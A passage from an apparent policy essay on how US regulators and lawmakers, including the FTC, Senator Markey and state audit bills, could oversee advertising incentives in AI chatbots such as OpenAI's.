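In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions, including how they make money from user engagement. That question is more relevant to ad incentives than anything in the EU's rules for ad repositories. But the companies write their own answers, and no auditor checks them against company records. OpenAI's answers about 2025 would also cover a period before it had ads.

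No public report found so far describes the companies' replies. The FTC can take years to complete such studies. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

U.S. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies in 2026 about their advertising safeguards and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot ads to minors, as Ji and colleagues note. OpenAI already has a policy against showing ads to minors, and the ban would make this a legal duty. But minors would still get answers from a model that the company may have chosen partly for its effect on adults who see ads.

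State measures on AI audits have other aims. Illinois's SB 315 targets catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, which clearly do not include an assistant's use of teasers to prolong a chat. California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. Rules like these could produce a profession able to carry out the audit described here, but they would not oblige any company to commission one.

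The FTC also has a general power to act against companies that deceive consumers, which gives OpenAI's advertising principles some legal weight. If release records showed that staff chose a model because it increased minutes per user, the FTC could argue that OpenAI's promise about time spent was deceptive. It would be harder to challenge OpenAI for choosing a model because it increased return visits.

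An FTC settlement can require regular outside assessments, as Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement did. But the agency would need some reason to suspect a broken promise before opening a case, and the best evidence would be in records only the company holds. As with Google's emails, the first sign might come from an employee or an unrelated lawsuit.
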